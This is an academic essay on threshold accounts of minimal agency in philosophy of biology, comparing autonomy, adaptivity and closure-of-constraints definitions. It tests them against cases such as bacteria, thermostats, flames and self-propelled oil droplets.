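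Barandiaran and colleagues infer an "ought" from this. Unlike a rock, which persists by inertia whatever happens in it, a cell persists only if certain things get done. So there are things it ought to do to continue, whether or not it is doing them. Jonas wrote of metabolism that "'To be' is its intrinsic goal." The facts about reaction rates are not in dispute, but critics can ask why a condition for continuing to exist should count as a norm.

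Meeting a norm can be a matter of degree, and the norm need not concern survival. Barandiaran and colleagues allow norms that arise from psychological or cultural forms of life, provided that the individual takes them up and that success or failure affects the individual in some way. McGann goes further and says that the concept of agency does not confine goals to what lies inside the agent's body. For example, a tailor cuts cloth well or badly by standards that depend on the fabric, her profession and what people will be wearing in a few months.

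### Five test cases

Barandiaran and colleagues apply the conditions to five cases. The last column shows whether the system is an agent in the interaction described. A kitten doesn't count as an agent while its mother warms it, but it may well be one when it crawls towards her.

| Interaction | Is the system an individual? | Is it the active source? | Does the interaction answer to its own norm? | Agent? |
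|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| A cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if it benefits the cell | No |
| A person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| A bacterium in metabolism-dependent chemotaxis | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The gas lacks individuality because its only boundary is the one the container imposes. Anything that lacks individuality also fails the other two conditions, because there is no system that could be a source or have a norm. The table therefore cannot contain a case that lacks only individuality.

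The osmosis and kitten cases both lack asymmetry. Water or sugar may cross a cell's membrane in a way that suits the cell, but if the cell's organisation does nothing to alter the flow, the cell benefits only by luck. The kitten needs its temperature to stay within certain limits, but its mother keeps it there. Likewise, an operation serves a surgical patient's norms, but the surgeon carries it out.

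Cummins (2014) argues in *Agency is Distinct from Autonomy* that the verdict on the kitten depends on how we frame the case. If we take the whole family of cats as the system, the source of the warming lies inside it, and the family seems to qualify as an agent. Cummins concedes that a family of cats may be a poor candidate for autonomy, which would weaken the example.

Cummins's objection to the tremor example is more serious. He argues that a tremor should not be attributed to the body as a whole, because it begins when one subsystem shifts from a steady state into oscillation. Barandiaran and colleagues say that an agent acts as a whole and is not driven by an isolated internal mechanism. By that standard, the tremor arguably fails on asymmetry as well as normativity. It is the only case in the table meant to fail only on normativity, so if Cummins is right, the table has no clear example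 of why normativity is a separate condition. The tremor still isn't an action, and the verdict in the last column stands.

Only the bacterium meets all three conditions. In chemotaxis, a cell moves up or down a chemical gradient. The bacterium's metabolism keeps it in existence and sets its norms, and by swimming up the gradient it reaches the food its metabolism needs. Cummins calls this bacterium the "central myth" of enactivism, meaning a story that organises many discussions, and he objects that real bacteria are more complex and more social. He also observes that the simplified swimming mechanism needs only one sensor, two modes of movement and a probabilistic link between them. An engineer could build the same mechanism, and nothing in it warrants talk of agency. Barandiaran and colleagues could accept most of this. In their account, the bacterium is an agent because its swimming feeds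 the metabolism that sustains it, which a copy of the swimming mechanism on its own would not do.

### The generative definition

The three conditions let us check whether something is an agent, but they don't say what kind of thing could meet them. Barandiaran and colleagues wanted a "generative" definition, one that describes an organisation from which all three would follow. In slightly simplified wording, a system S is an agent for a particular coupling C with an environment E if and only if:

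1. S is an open autonomous system in E.
   - S is a network of interdependent processes. Each depends on at least one other process in the network and enables at least one other, and any of them would tend to run down in isolation.
   - E consists of those processes outside S that can affect S and that S affects.
   - S depends on certain conditions, which S itself specifies and which depend in turn on E.
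2. S modulates C adaptively.
   - S alters the constraints that determine the coupling.
   - The alteration helps to maintain some of the processes that make up S.

Autonomy here means the organisation of a network of processes that sustain one another and would run down if separated. It does not mean working unsupervised.

Individuality follows from the mutual dependence of the processes. A bacterium depends on the sugar in its pond, but the sugar's existence does not depend on the bacterium, so the sugar falls outside the system even though the bacterium can use it up. This test is supposed to be objective, since it refers to what sustains what and not to anyone's purposes.

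The wording is too loose, however. Two bacteria in separate ponds would together pass the test, because every process in the pair depends on some other process and enables some other. The word "interdependent" is presumably meant to exclude this by requiring every process in the network to depend, at least indirectly, on every other. This reading answers Cummins's example of a family of cats. The kitten's temperature depends on the mother, but her metabolism would carry on without the kitten, so the two do not form a single autonomous system.

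Normativity follows from the same mutual dependence combined with the system's dependence on outside conditions. Such a network can break down in particular ways, each of which corresponds to a norm. Thus the protocell has one norm for the rate at which food comes in and another for the rate at which it replaces its membrane.

Asymmetry follows from the second half of the definition, which requires the system to change how it interacts with its environment and to benefit from the change. "Adaptively" means only that the change helps to maintain some part of the system, which is less than the capacity for adaptivity that other autonomy theorists require. The two halves also form a loop, in which the organisation sets the norms, the norms bear on how the system modulates its coupling, and the modulation helps to sustain the organisation.

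Barandiaran and colleagues claim that the definition is not circular, since none of its terms presupposes agency. Cummins doubts this, because "modulates" seems to need a modulator, and a modulator sounds like an agent. The definition can probably withstand the objection, because it defines modulation as a change in constraints that depends on S, and a rusting valve can change the flow through a pipe without being an agent.

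They also explain what it means for one process to depend on another. A process X may depend on Y because Y sets a condition under which X is stable, supplies the materials or energy that X uses, or limits what X can do so that it works in a certain way. These relations can hold among chemical reactions, tissues, patterns of brain activity, loops of perception and movement, or social habits.

For this reason, life is sufficient for agency but not necessary. A living thing satisfies the definition whenever its circumstances require it to regulate its interactions. Something without a metabolism could also satisfy it, if its processes sustained one another in the same way and its behaviour helped to keep them going. Barandiaran and colleagues suggest habits and the coherence of behaviour as possible bases for such a system, whereas Ruiz-Mirazo and Moreno tie autonomy to metabolism. Barandiaran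 and colleagues exclude systems that only satisfy norms imposed from outside, for instance by optimising a function someone else has set.

### Regulation without a controller

A footnote in the 2009 paper adds a requirement that the definition leaves implicit: no separate part of the agent may regulate the coupling. If a subsystem regulated it by a fixed rule, regardless of the state of the rest of the agent, Barandiaran and colleagues say that the subsystem would act on the agent as an external constraint, even though it was inside the agent's body. They suggest that, as a matter of logical necessity, only modulation that emerges from the system as a whole could be sensitive to the norms of the whole.

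It is hard to see how one part could be responsible for regulation, and only slightly easier to see how a whole could be. In his 2025 paper, Barandiaran uses the example of a thin layer of liquid heated from below. Above a certain temperature difference, the liquid organises itself into convection cells. No molecule directs the others, but the overall pattern of flow constrains where each one goes, and we can't explain the motion without mentioning the pattern. The example makes it plausible that a whole can constrain its parts, but it doesn't show how a whole could respond to its own norms, which the 2009 paper lists as an open problem.

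Reflexes are a difficult case for the definition. When someone touches a hot pan, a circuit through the spinal cord pulls the hand away with little involvement from the rest of the body. The movement protects her, and her body built and maintains the circuit. The reflex therefore seems to satisfy every clause of the definition, but it looks like the kind of fixed and independent mechanism that the footnote rules out. Barandiaran and colleagues raise this problem but leave it unsolved. If a reflex can meet the definition but not the footnote's additional requirement, then the requirement does not follow from the definition, and they would have to argue for it separately.

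The trouble may extend to bacteria. The table specifies *metabolism-dependent* chemotaxis, and *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* (Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo, 2010) explains why that phrase matters. Since Julius Adler's work in the 1960s, researchers had mostly studied bacterial chemotaxis as independent of metabolism, and all the available simulations assumed the same. On this view, the state of a cell's metabolism does not affect how it swims. Swimming may still bring the cell to food and so help to maintain it, but it would be close to a reflex. More recent studies had found many patterns of chemotaxis that do depend on metabolism, and Egbert and colleagues built what they describe as the simplest artificial protocell model capable of such chemotaxis.

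Bacteria swimming towards sugar are therefore a clear case of agency only if their metabolism helps to direct their movement. Barandiaran and colleagues could drop the ban on separate controllers and accept reflexes as minimal actions. If they keep the ban, they must accept that some bacteria may swim towards sugar without acting.

### What the definition leaves open

Agents also change their surroundings in ways that they later depend on. Barandiaran and colleagues ask whether environmental features that recurrently depend on an agent should count as part of it, and what status tools have. A beaver and its dam depend on each other, since the beaver maintains the dam and relies on the pond behind it. Under Barandiaran and colleagues' test for individuality, the dam may therefore count as part of the individual. Some readers will accept this, while others will take it as evidence that mutual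 dependence identifies something larger than the agent.

By 2009, no one had built a model that captured the whole definition. Some models showed how a chemical network could form and maintain itself but explained little about its behaviour. Models from robotics dealt with sensing and movement, but in systems whose continued existence depended on neither. A few researchers, including Ruiz-Mirazo and Fabio Mavelli with their simulations of minimal cells, had begun to explore the area between these two approaches.

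The most serious gap is in the equations. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that the modeller can often choose whether to treat something as a parameter that the agent modulates or as another variable in the coupling. In the leaky cell, the membrane's permeability, k, was a parameter, and the cell's control over it made the exchange asymmetrical. But we could equally well treat k as part of the cell's state. That state would then consist of S and k, each changing at its own rate, and the system would fit the two symmetrical equations that also describe a rock, even though nothing physical had changed.

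Their partial answer is that some constraints, such as the diver's relation to the cliff edge, are hard to rewrite as variables in a way that restores the symmetry. This may help with the diver, but not with the cell, whose permeability is easy to rewrite. They suggest that the asymmetry might instead be one of complexity, between the mechanisms that generate behaviour and the coupling itself, but think progress is more likely to come from linking asymmetry to normativity. On that approach, it would not matter whether k was a parameter or a variable, only whether the cell changed it according to its own needs. Asymmetry would then no longer be an independent test, and the definition would depend more heavily on the claim that those needs are norms for the cell itself.

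## Stricter and looser thresholds among autonomy theorists

Barandiaran and colleagues' 2009 definition is one of several threshold accounts. Other autonomy theorists also start from self-maintenance, but they disagree about what else a system needs to be an agent. Some require more than the 2009 definition and others less, so a simple enough protocell is an agent on one account but not on another. Each theorist gives a reason for drawing the line where they do, but a critic could take their disagreement as a sign that the line is arbitrary.

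### Adaptivity

Di Paolo's *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* (2005) argues that autopoiesis, or self-production, is not enough to give a system a stake in what happens to it. Self-production is all or nothing, because a cell either keeps rebuilding its network and membrane or falls apart. Suppose a cell bursts when its volume reaches 100 units. It produces itself at both 60 and 95, so the definition of autopoiesis gives no reason to say it is worse off at 95. The definition also doesn't require the cell to do anything about the swelling. A purely self-producing cell can survive in a steady environment, but it cannot adapt when conditions change.

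Di Paolo therefore added adaptivity, the capacity to detect and correct drift towards the limit of viability before reaching it. Let V be the cell's volume and V_max the volume at which it bursts. Now imagine two cells, both with V = 95. One is swelling by a unit a minute and will burst in five minutes, while the other is shrinking and is in no danger. Their states are the same but their tendencies differ, and an adaptive cell has to respond to the tendency. When V is close to V_max and

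dV/dt > 0

the cell changes something, such as the rate at which it pumps out salt, so that dV/dt falls or turns negative before V reaches V_max.

The definition is fairly lenient. The cell doesn't have to do anything while V is far from the limit, and slowing the drift can be enough if it keeps V from crossing the limit. Di Paolo also requires the capacity only "in some circumstances", so a cell that copes with rainwater but not with bleach is still adaptive.

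As the definition uses the word "detect", the cell only has to respond in a physically different way and does not need a mind. A thermostat also responds differently to a cooling room and a warming one, but it has no viability limit of its own, since it will not fall apart if the room freezes. Adaptivity therefore supplements self-maintenance and cannot replace it.

Once a cell is adaptive, conditions can be better or worse for it, not just survivable or fatal. The limits of what an organism can survive can also change. Kiverstein and Rietveld (2018), in *Reconceiving representation-hungry cognition*, repeat the example of a patient who takes slowly rising doses of a poisonous drug for a life-threatening illness. Her body adjusts until she depends on an amount that would poison most people, so the drug's value for her changes even though its chemistry stays the same.

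Agency requires more than adaptivity. A system can correct drift by rearranging its own chemistry, without acting on its surroundings. An adaptive agent corrects drift by changing its exchange with its surroundings, for instance by swimming out of water that is too dilute. This condition is stricter than the one in the 2009 definition, which Di Paolo co-wrote.

### Closure of constraints

Alvaro Moreno and the philosopher Matteo Mossio base their account of agency on a more exact description of self-maintenance. Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, complain that the theory of autopoiesis never specifies which parts of a cell depend on one another, or how a cell differs from any other circular chain of events. They begin by separating processes, in which things change or get used up, from constraints, which affect a process without being altered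 by it. More exactly, C is a constraint on the process A → B over a time scale τ if:

1. B comes about differently with C than without it.
2. The features of C that make the difference stay the same over τ.

An enzyme, for example, speeds up a reaction and is unchanged afterward. Blood vessels carry oxygen close to every cell and keep their shape while it travels. Without them, oxygen would move only by diffusion.

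Enzymes and blood vessels do wear out over longer periods, so something has to repair or replace them. If one constraint channels the process that produces another, the second depends on the first. A set of constraints is closed when each one depends directly on at least one other in the set, at least one other depends on it, and the set cannot be divided into two smaller closed sets.

In a much simplified cell, for example, ribosomes, the structures that build proteins, make an enzyme that speeds up the production of membrane molecules. The membrane holds in the materials from which the cell assembles new ribosomes, so the ribosomes, enzyme and membrane form a closed set. If the cell lives in a pond, the pond bed also constrains what happens to it by keeping the water in, but the bed is outside the set because the cell does nothing to maintain it. A sticky film that the cell leaves on a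 stone and never uses is also outside the set, because the cell produces the film but does not depend on it.

The definition solves a problem with the 2009 wording, which seemed to let two bacteria in separate ponds count as one system. The two bacteria are not one closed system, because their constraints form two closed sets. Montévil and Mossio also exclude the water cycle. Sea, cloud, rain and river turn into one another, but none of them constrains the rest, and we can describe the whole cycle in terms of outside conditions such as the sun and the ground.

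Closure may also help with the leaky cell, where the modeller seemed free to treat the membrane's permeability as a parameter or as a variable. For Montévil and Mossio, whether something counts as a constraint depends on the time scale. A channel that keeps its shape while molecules pass through it constrains their passage, even if the cell closes it a minute later. A modeller still has to decide which process to describe, but whether the channel stays the same during that process is a matter of fact.

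In principle, a system either has closure or does not, which suits a threshold account. This does not imply that every closed system is an organism, and Montévil and Mossio deny that closure defines an organism. Mossio and Bich (2017), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, allow that an ecosystem might be closed but think it highly unlikely that anything outside biology is.

### Minimal and adaptive agents

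A closed system still needs food and energy from outside. For Moreno and Mossio, agency is what a system's constraints do when they govern this exchange with the environment and so help to maintain the whole set of constraints. A minimal agent is a closed system with constraints of this kind, such as the pumps and channels in a cell membrane. An ecosystem might have closure but lack such constraints, in which case it would not be an agent.

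An adaptive agent can also modify these functions when conditions change. Moreno and Mossio hold that a closed system with this ability is autonomous and therefore alive. They reason that an adaptive agent's identity depends less on circumstances because it can switch to another way of existing when the first stops working, while a minimal agent maintains only one.

Bich, Mossio and colleagues (2015), in *Biological regulation*, add a requirement about mechanism. In many reaction networks, a product that builds up slows the reaction that makes it, so the network can return to its usual state without a dedicated controller. They call this stability and reserve "regulation" for control by a dedicated subsystem that is "dynamically decoupled" from what it controls, meaning roughly that its activity does not simply follow from the processes it controls. One of their cases is the lac operon, a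 group of genes that lets some bacteria digest lactose. A repressor protein blocks these genes until a product of lactose binds to it and makes it release the DNA. The repressor controls whether the cell makes the enzymes that digest lactose, but does not digest any sugar itself.

Moreno applies this requirement to agency. *Motility Control of Symbionts and Organelles by the Eukaryotic Cell* (Militello, 2019) describes Moreno's minimal agent as a self-producing network with a decoupled subsystem that modulates the system's action on its environment according to the conditions it detects. Such an agent seeks to improve its situation as well as avoid harmful tendencies. The label "minimal" is confusing because this agent must meet a stricter condition than the minimal agent Moreno described with Mossio.

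It also seems to conflict with the 2009 paper's ban on separate controllers. The conflict is partial, because the ban covers parts that follow a fixed rule, while the rest of the organism produces Moreno's subsystem, which works for the benefit of the whole. But the two accounts treat bacterial chemotaxis very differently. Bich and colleagues use it as a standard example of regulation because a distinct signalling pathway controls the swimming. Barandiaran and colleagues are sure that swimming is an action only when metabolism influences it. A simple protocell whose metabolism steered it directly, with no separate pathway, would clearly be an agent on Barandiaran's account but apparently not on Moreno's.

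Autonomy theorists have not settled whether an agent must be adaptive. Every known organism is adaptive, so studying existing organisms cannot answer the question. In *On Minimal Autonomous Agency* (2018), Moreno distinguishes the simplest known agent from the simplest possible one, which might be made in a laboratory or might have arisen during the origin of life. The simplest possible agent might be much simpler than any bacterium. Even so, he thinks researchers who want to build an agent need to study how living things became agents.

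The best reason to keep the lower category is that it isolates what all agents have in common. Minimal and adaptive agents might also turn out to be separate stages in the origin of life, and researchers would then need a word for the earlier stage. But a system that treats its environment the same way whatever happens looks more like a working organ than an agent. This intuition has some force, but it does not follow from individuality, asymmetry and normativity as Barandiaran and colleagues define them, so anyone who wants to require adaptivity has to argue for it as a further condition.

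### Pumping ions

Kepa Ruiz-Mirazo and Moreno offer a candidate for agency that sets a lower threshold than any swimming bacterium does. Their candidate is a cell that actively pumps ions across its membrane. Water tends to flow into a cell by osmosis because the cell is full of dissolved molecules that cannot easily leave, and if nothing counters this, the cell swells and may burst. Pumping ions out, against the direction in which they would drift, reduces the inflow. The pump uses energy from the cell's own metabolism, which it helps to preserve by protecting the cell.

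Such a cell doesn't have to move or sense anything at a distance. Less may be enough because, as Moreno and Etxeberria (2005) argue, self-construction and action on the environment are two aspects of a single organisation in the most basic autonomous systems, and are only conceptually distinct. When a cell pumps ions, for example, the same reactions keep it intact and change its surroundings.

Whether the pumping cell is adaptive depends on the pump. If the pump always runs at the same rate, it may keep V steady in ordinary pond water. But when rain dilutes the pond, water enters faster and V rises towards V_max because the pump does not speed up. If the pump speeds up as the cell swells, the cell corrects its own drift and meets Di Paolo's condition. The cell with the constant pump could be a minimal agent in Moreno and Mossio's sense, but only the cell with the responsive pump could be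 an adaptive one. In his recent restatement, Barandiaran also accepts a protocell whose membrane modulates the flow of food and waste as a minimal candidate, although he says that we most readily recognise motion as agency.

A threshold based on motion would exclude some living things that are hard to rule out as agents. *Buchnera aphidicola*, a bacterium that lives inside pea aphids, cannot swim, but it still has genes for parts of a flagellum, the whip-like structure that bacteria swim with. It probably uses the proteins to transport other proteins. Militello argues that restricting the movement of such bacteria limits their agency but does not necessarily abolish it. That seems more plausible than saying an organism stopped being an agent when it lost its means of swimming.

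### Habits that sustain themselves

All these accounts derive an agent's norms from its continued existence, but not everything agents do seems to be aimed at survival. Reproduction can use a great deal of an animal's energy and expose it to danger. A person may practise the piano for years without living any longer. An autonomy theorist has to either deny that all norms come from self-maintenance or find something other than the body that these activities maintain.

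Barandiaran and Di Paolo prefer the second answer and developed it with Thomas Buhrmann in the book *Sensorimotor Life* (2017). They argue that habits of perceiving and acting can also form a self-maintaining network, which is what they mean by sensorimotor autonomy. When a pianist plays, she strengthens the links between what she hears and how her hands move, which makes it easier for her to play again. If she stops for long enough, the links weaken, so a habit is precarious in much the same way as a membrane. Habits also sustain one another. Reading music gives the pianist new pieces to practise, and practising keeps her reading music.

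A network like this supplies norms that have nothing to do with staying alive. A wrong note disrupts a pianist's playing, and she hears it as a mistake, even though it doesn't threaten her metabolism. The two kinds of norm can conflict, as when each cigarette helps sustain a smoker's habit but damages his lungs.

The smoker is also a difficult case because, if whatever sustains a habit counts as a success, then giving in to a compulsion always counts as a success, and few people would call that acting by one's own norms. A defender could reply that the norm belongs to the whole network of habits and not to any single one. A compulsion that crowds out the smoker's other activities would then be a failure by the standard of his own habits. But many smokers keep their other habits, so the reply covers only the worst cases.

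Sensorimotor autonomy could allow for agents without metabolism. An animal's habits depend on its living body, but they may depend on it only in the way a bacterium depends on the sugar around it, which is not part of the bacterium. If the body only supplies the conditions under which habits can sustain one another, something that is not alive might supply those conditions too. Modellers have begun to explore this possibility with simulated robots.

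Moreno and Etxeberria hold that sensing and moving are themselves metabolic in the simplest agents, and that action became distinguishable from self-construction only later in evolution, in a trend connected with larger bodies. If they are right, habits on Earth grew out of metabolism, but a habit network with a different history might not need a metabolism.

### Agency in every living thing

Rosslenbroich, Kümmell and Bembé (2024), in *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms*, drop the requirement that an agent act on its surroundings. In their view there is no life without agency, because staying alive is itself something an organism does. They point out that every hour a resting person's cells turn over about 1.7 kilograms of ATP, the molecule that carries energy within cells. A cell also keeps its membrane at the right fluidity, building in more unsaturated fats if the membrane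 starts to harden and more saturated ones if it becomes too loose.

Rosslenbroich and colleagues openly disagree with Moreno about which processes count as agency. Moreno separates constitutive processes, which make a system what it is, from interactive processes, which manage its relations with the environment, and he counts only the interactive ones as agency. A cell's adjustment of its membrane fats looks adaptive, since the cell corrects a drift in either direction, but it is an internal repair. Moreno would therefore call it constitutive, while Rosslenbroich and colleagues call it agency.

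They argue that internal and external activities constantly influence and constrain one another, and are therefore aspects of a single principle. Moreno and Etxeberria's claim about the simplest cells partly supports this view. Still, two activities can depend on each other and remain different, as breathing and digestion do. If we count both internal and external activities as agency, we need another term to distinguish a cell that pumps out salt from one that only repairs itself.

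Above the threshold, Rosslenbroich and colleagues distinguish five levels:

1. Organismic agency is the basic work of staying alive, such as running a metabolism and maintaining a membrane.
2. Ontogenetic agency is growth and maturation, as when a plant produces leaves, then blossoms, then fruit.
3. Directed agency covers activity towards the environment in which the goal is tied to the action itself. It includes reflexes, instincts and a bacterium's movement up a gradient.
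4. Directed agency with extended flexibility involves a choice between ways of reaching a goal. A lion can break off one line of attack and try another.
5. Agency with a preconceived goal involves a plan that the agent can hold in mind apart from its present situation. A person can plan a meal for the day after tomorrow, but a well-fed lion does not plan its next hunt.

The last three levels have no sharp boundaries between them. Rosslenbroich and colleagues find level 5 mainly in humans, with possible beginnings in apes and some birds. Single-celled organisms show mostly levels 1 and 3, so not every organism goes through the levels in order. A cell can also change level. Cells in a tissue largely lose their individual directed behaviour, but Rosslenbroich and colleagues cite experiments in which cells taken out of normal tissue found their way through mazes.

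They count reflexes as directed agency, which avoids a problem that Barandiaran and colleagues left unsolved. They also cite Potter and Mitchell, who say that a bacterium's metabolic state constantly modulates its chemotaxis pathway. If this is true of bacteria generally, the typical swimming bacterium has both the separate pathway that Moreno asks for and the sensitivity to metabolism that Barandiaran and colleagues want.

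Rosslenbroich and colleagues thus combine a threshold with a graded scale. In their account, a thermostat has no agency, a bacterium has some and a person has far more. A continuum theorist could accept all five levels and still ask why agency should vary gradually among living things but begin abruptly with life. Rosslenbroich and colleagues answer that life is a distinct kind of reality, but they start from that assumption, so their answer will not persuade someone who doubts that there is a sharp boundary between living and nonliving things.

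| Account | Condition added to self-maintenance | Lowest system admitted | Is life required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barandiaran and colleagues | The system modulates its coupling in a way that helps to maintain it | A protocell that controls what crosses its membrane | No |
| Di Paolo | It corrects drift towards its viability limit by changing its exchange with the environment | A cell that responds to drift before the limit | The definition of adaptivity does not mention life |
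| Ruiz-Mirazo and Moreno | It spends its own energy to control what crosses its membrane | A cell that pumps ions | A metabolism is |
| Moreno and Mossio, minimal agent | Its constraints are closed, and some of them govern its exchange with the environment | Possibly a forerunner of living cells | Not strictly |
| Moreno and Mossio, adaptive agent | It can also modify how it interacts when conditions change | A bacterium | Yes, since any such system counts as living |
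| Sensorimotor autonomy | None, but what maintains itself is a network of habits | An animal with habits, or possibly a machine | No |
| Rosslenbroich and colleagues | None beyond being alive | Any living cell | Yes |

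## Whether the thresholds prevent overattribution

Autonomy theorists disagree about protocells, but they all want to exclude things that merely look like agents. Psychologists have known since the 1940s that a thing can do very little and still look like an agent.

### Seeing agents in moving shapes

For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), Heider and Simmel made a film of about two and a half minutes by moving two cardboard triangles and a cardboard disc slightly between frames. The shapes move in and around a rectangle with an opening like a door. Heider and Simmel showed the film twice to 34 female undergraduates and asked them only to write down what happened. One woman described it almost entirely in geometrical terms, though even she called the large triangle "he" at one point. The other 33 described the movements as the actions of living things, mostly people but in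 two cases birds. Nineteen told a connected story, such as one about two men fighting over a girl.

Heider and Simmel told another 36 women to treat the shapes as people, and 35 of them called the large triangle aggressive, bad-tempered or something similar. Another 44 women watched the film played backwards. All but two still saw human actions, though their stories varied much more.

The 34 women given neutral instructions provide the best evidence, because nobody had suggested to them that the shapes were people. They probably didn't believe that pieces of cardboard have emotions, and they were right that somebody had arranged a chase, since the experimenters had staged one. The film therefore shows that a pattern of movement is enough to create the impression of an agent, even when the only agents are the people moving the cardboard.

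Later films have had similar effects. For *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes*, researchers made 32 new colour animations with various social plots and showed them to 66 people. According to the review *When shapes are more than shapes*, such films can convey rich stories in 13 to 23 seconds, using many kinds of shape and plots that don't involve a fight. *Revisiting the Heider and Simmel experiment for social meaning attribution* compared an ordinary screen with a virtual reality headset and suggests that viewers wearing the headset formed stronger emotional connections with the shapes.

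Macrine (2026), in *The Embodied Hijack*, reviews an evolutionary explanation of overattribution. An ancestor who mistook a rustle for a predator lost a little energy, but one who missed a real predator might have died, so natural selection favoured seeing agents too often. Macrine thinks this explains why people respond to a chatbot as if it were a person, but not why they continue after accepting that it has no inner life. She hypothesises that fluency still triggers the response, whatever a person believes, because every fluent, responsive speaker our ancestors met was a living body. The hypothesis is testable, but her paper is theoretical and does not test it.

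This makes behaviour alone a weak test of agency. In the neutral group, 33 of 34 viewers had the impression of an agent when none was on the screen. Even if real agents always gave that impression, the impression would be only 34/33, or about 1.03, times as likely with an agent as without one. This figure applies only to movements as suggestive as those in the film, but disputed cases often involve them. Some researchers cited in *Perceiving animacy from kinematics* consider even self-propelled motion an ambiguous sign of life.

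### Thermostats, flames and storms

A thermostat comes closer to meeting the asymmetry condition than we might expect, because its switch changes how much heat the room receives. It fails the individuality condition because people decide whether the heater and the wiring belong to it, and the normativity condition because people choose the temperature. Stapleton and Froese (2015), in *Is Collective Agency a Coherent Idea?*, make the same criticism of applying the word "agent" to robots and software, whose existence does not depend on what they do. The same questions have different answers for a bacterium, so asking them of a thermostat isn't special pleading.

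An unusual thermostat would be harder to exclude. Suppose its battery fails in the cold, and it hangs in a cabin where only the heater it controls keeps the battery warm. The battery powers the switch, the switch controls the heater, and the heater keeps the battery working. Each process depends on another, and all of them would stop if they were separated. Under a literal reading of the 2009 definition, the cabin's heating system might be an agent. Closure of constraints excludes it, because nothing in the cabin makes or repairs the switch.

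A candle flame raises the same problem, and it isn't a contrived example. It melts and vaporises its own fuel, and its hot gas rises and draws in fresh air, which supplies it with oxygen. Tomczyk (2024), in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, grants that a flame or a hurricane forms a dynamic unity that interacts with its environment, but thinks we would definitely not call either an agent. As *Living systems* points out, we don't say that a flame consumes wax because it seeks to preserve itself. But these are intuitions, and a threshold account needs a reason to exclude the flame.

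Tomczyk finds a criterion that would exclude a flame in the work of the physicist Howard Pattee, who held that action requires a choice between alternatives. A flame has no alternatives, but it is unclear whether a bacterium has any either. Excluding the flame this way also requires a large assumption because, as Tomczyk acknowledges, Pattee's idea presupposes a kind of causation beyond the ordinary working of physical laws.

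Adaptivity excludes the flame more simply, because a flame that is about to go out does nothing to prevent it. Closure of constraints also excludes the flame, which burns away the wick that channels its fuel and builds nothing to replace it. Di Paolo introduced adaptivity to explain how conditions could be better or worse for a cell, and Mossio, Bich and Moreno (2013) describe closure as a regime distinctive of living systems, so neither requirement seems to have been devised just to exclude flames.

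García-Valdecasas (2021) argues in *On the naturalisation of teleology* that autocatalysis, in which a product speeds up the reaction that makes it, already has the defining features of autopoiesis. Weber and Varela, who had already distinguished such reactions from autopoiesis, could point to the cell's membrane as the difference. Barandiaran and colleagues cannot rely on the membrane, because they want their definition to cover networks of habits as well as cells. Extending the definition further beyond cells makes it harder to exclude flames and simple reactions.

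A hurricane draws its energy from warm seawater, and its winds speed up the evaporation that supplies that energy. Like Barandiaran's tornado, it may satisfy the asymmetry condition. The adaptivity requirement excludes the hurricane because it drifts with the surrounding winds and weakens when they carry it over land or cold water.

If a hurricane is not an agent because it cannot turn towards its energy source, a similar structure that can might be one. *Self-preserving mechanisms in motile oil droplets* (Egbert 2021) describes an experiment in which metal spheres four millimetres across, partly submerged in oil and under high voltage, arranged themselves into branching trees. The trees need the voltage to persist, and they reorient themselves to span it. Certain simulated chemical patterns also move towards what sustains them. A theorist who relies on adaptivity alone may have to count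 such structures as agents, whereas one who requires closure can exclude them along with the hurricane.

Not all enactivists want a sharp line here. Virgo (2016), in *Towards an enactive origin of life*, proposes using dissipative structures, which last only while energy flows through them, as "model organisms" for studying life. This suggests that they share more with organisms than Rosslenbroich and colleagues would allow, though it does not make them agents.

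### Self-propelled oil droplets

Hanczyc, Toyota and colleagues (2007), in *Fatty Acid Chemistry at the Oil−Water Interface*, made oil droplets that look much more like agents than a flame does. They loaded oil with a compound that reacts with water to form a fatty acid, then put droplets of the oil into a watery solution of fatty acid. The droplets kept moving because convection inside them carried fresh compound to the surface, where it reacted. In chemical gradients they moved in a particular direction, as bacteria do in chemotaxis. Some eventually turned into clumps resembling layered membranes.

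Hanczyc (2014) explains in *Droplets* that such a droplet moves away from its own waste for minutes or hours, until it runs out of fuel or the waste slows the reaction. Simpler droplets have moved through a maze by following a gradient, and Hanczyc compares their motion to a ball rolling downhill. They carry no fuel and undergo no reaction, which anyone who judged them only by their route through the maze would miss.

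The 2007 droplets fail because their movement does not help to maintain them. Oil in water holds together without a supply of energy, so a droplet that never moved would last just as long. Egbert agrees that the droplet does not preserve itself but suggests that three processes it carries might together preserve themselves. The reaction on the surface makes the surface tension uneven, the uneven tension makes the surface flow, and the flow propels the droplet. Unlike the droplet, these processes need a constant supply of energy.

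Egbert tested the idea in computer simulations based on the laboratory droplets. A free droplet moved towards a chemical that its reaction needed, but it used up its fuel sooner than a droplet held in place. Both made the same total amount of product, so moving only made the reaction end sooner.

Droplets that could pick up fuel from their surroundings did better. A free droplet made more product than a stationary one, and it moved back and forth between the sources of the two chemicals it needed, each time heading for the one that was limiting the reaction. When Egbert made one chemical harder to absorb, the droplet settled closer to that chemical's source. In a dish where it could exhaust its supplies, it became trapped behind its own depleted trail.

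Such a process seems to correct its own shortages without a separate controller. Other researchers have called the movement of real droplets a basic form of autonomous agency. In the model, however, the reaction still ran, though more slowly, in refuelling droplets that could not move. Motion helps the reaction but is not strictly necessary for it, so a theorist could deny that the three processes form an autonomous network. Closure excludes them more firmly, since they do nothing to maintain the oil surface on which they run. On the looser thresholds, a refuelling droplet remains a borderline case.

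### Ecosystems, colonies and companies

Moreno and Mossio's reason for excluding ecosystems holds only if none of an ecosystem's constraints governs its exchange with its surroundings, which is partly an empirical question. A large forest returns water to the air and so helps produce the rain it depends on. The forest therefore seems to change its exchange with its environment in a way that helps maintain it.

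The normativity requirement might exclude the forest instead. If a clear lake fills with algae, anglers will say that it has deteriorated, but the algae are flourishing and the lake still contains an ecosystem. It is hard to identify a standard of the lake's own that it now fails to meet. This is a principled reason for excluding ecosystems, but it works only if the ecosystem has no identity that the change destroys.

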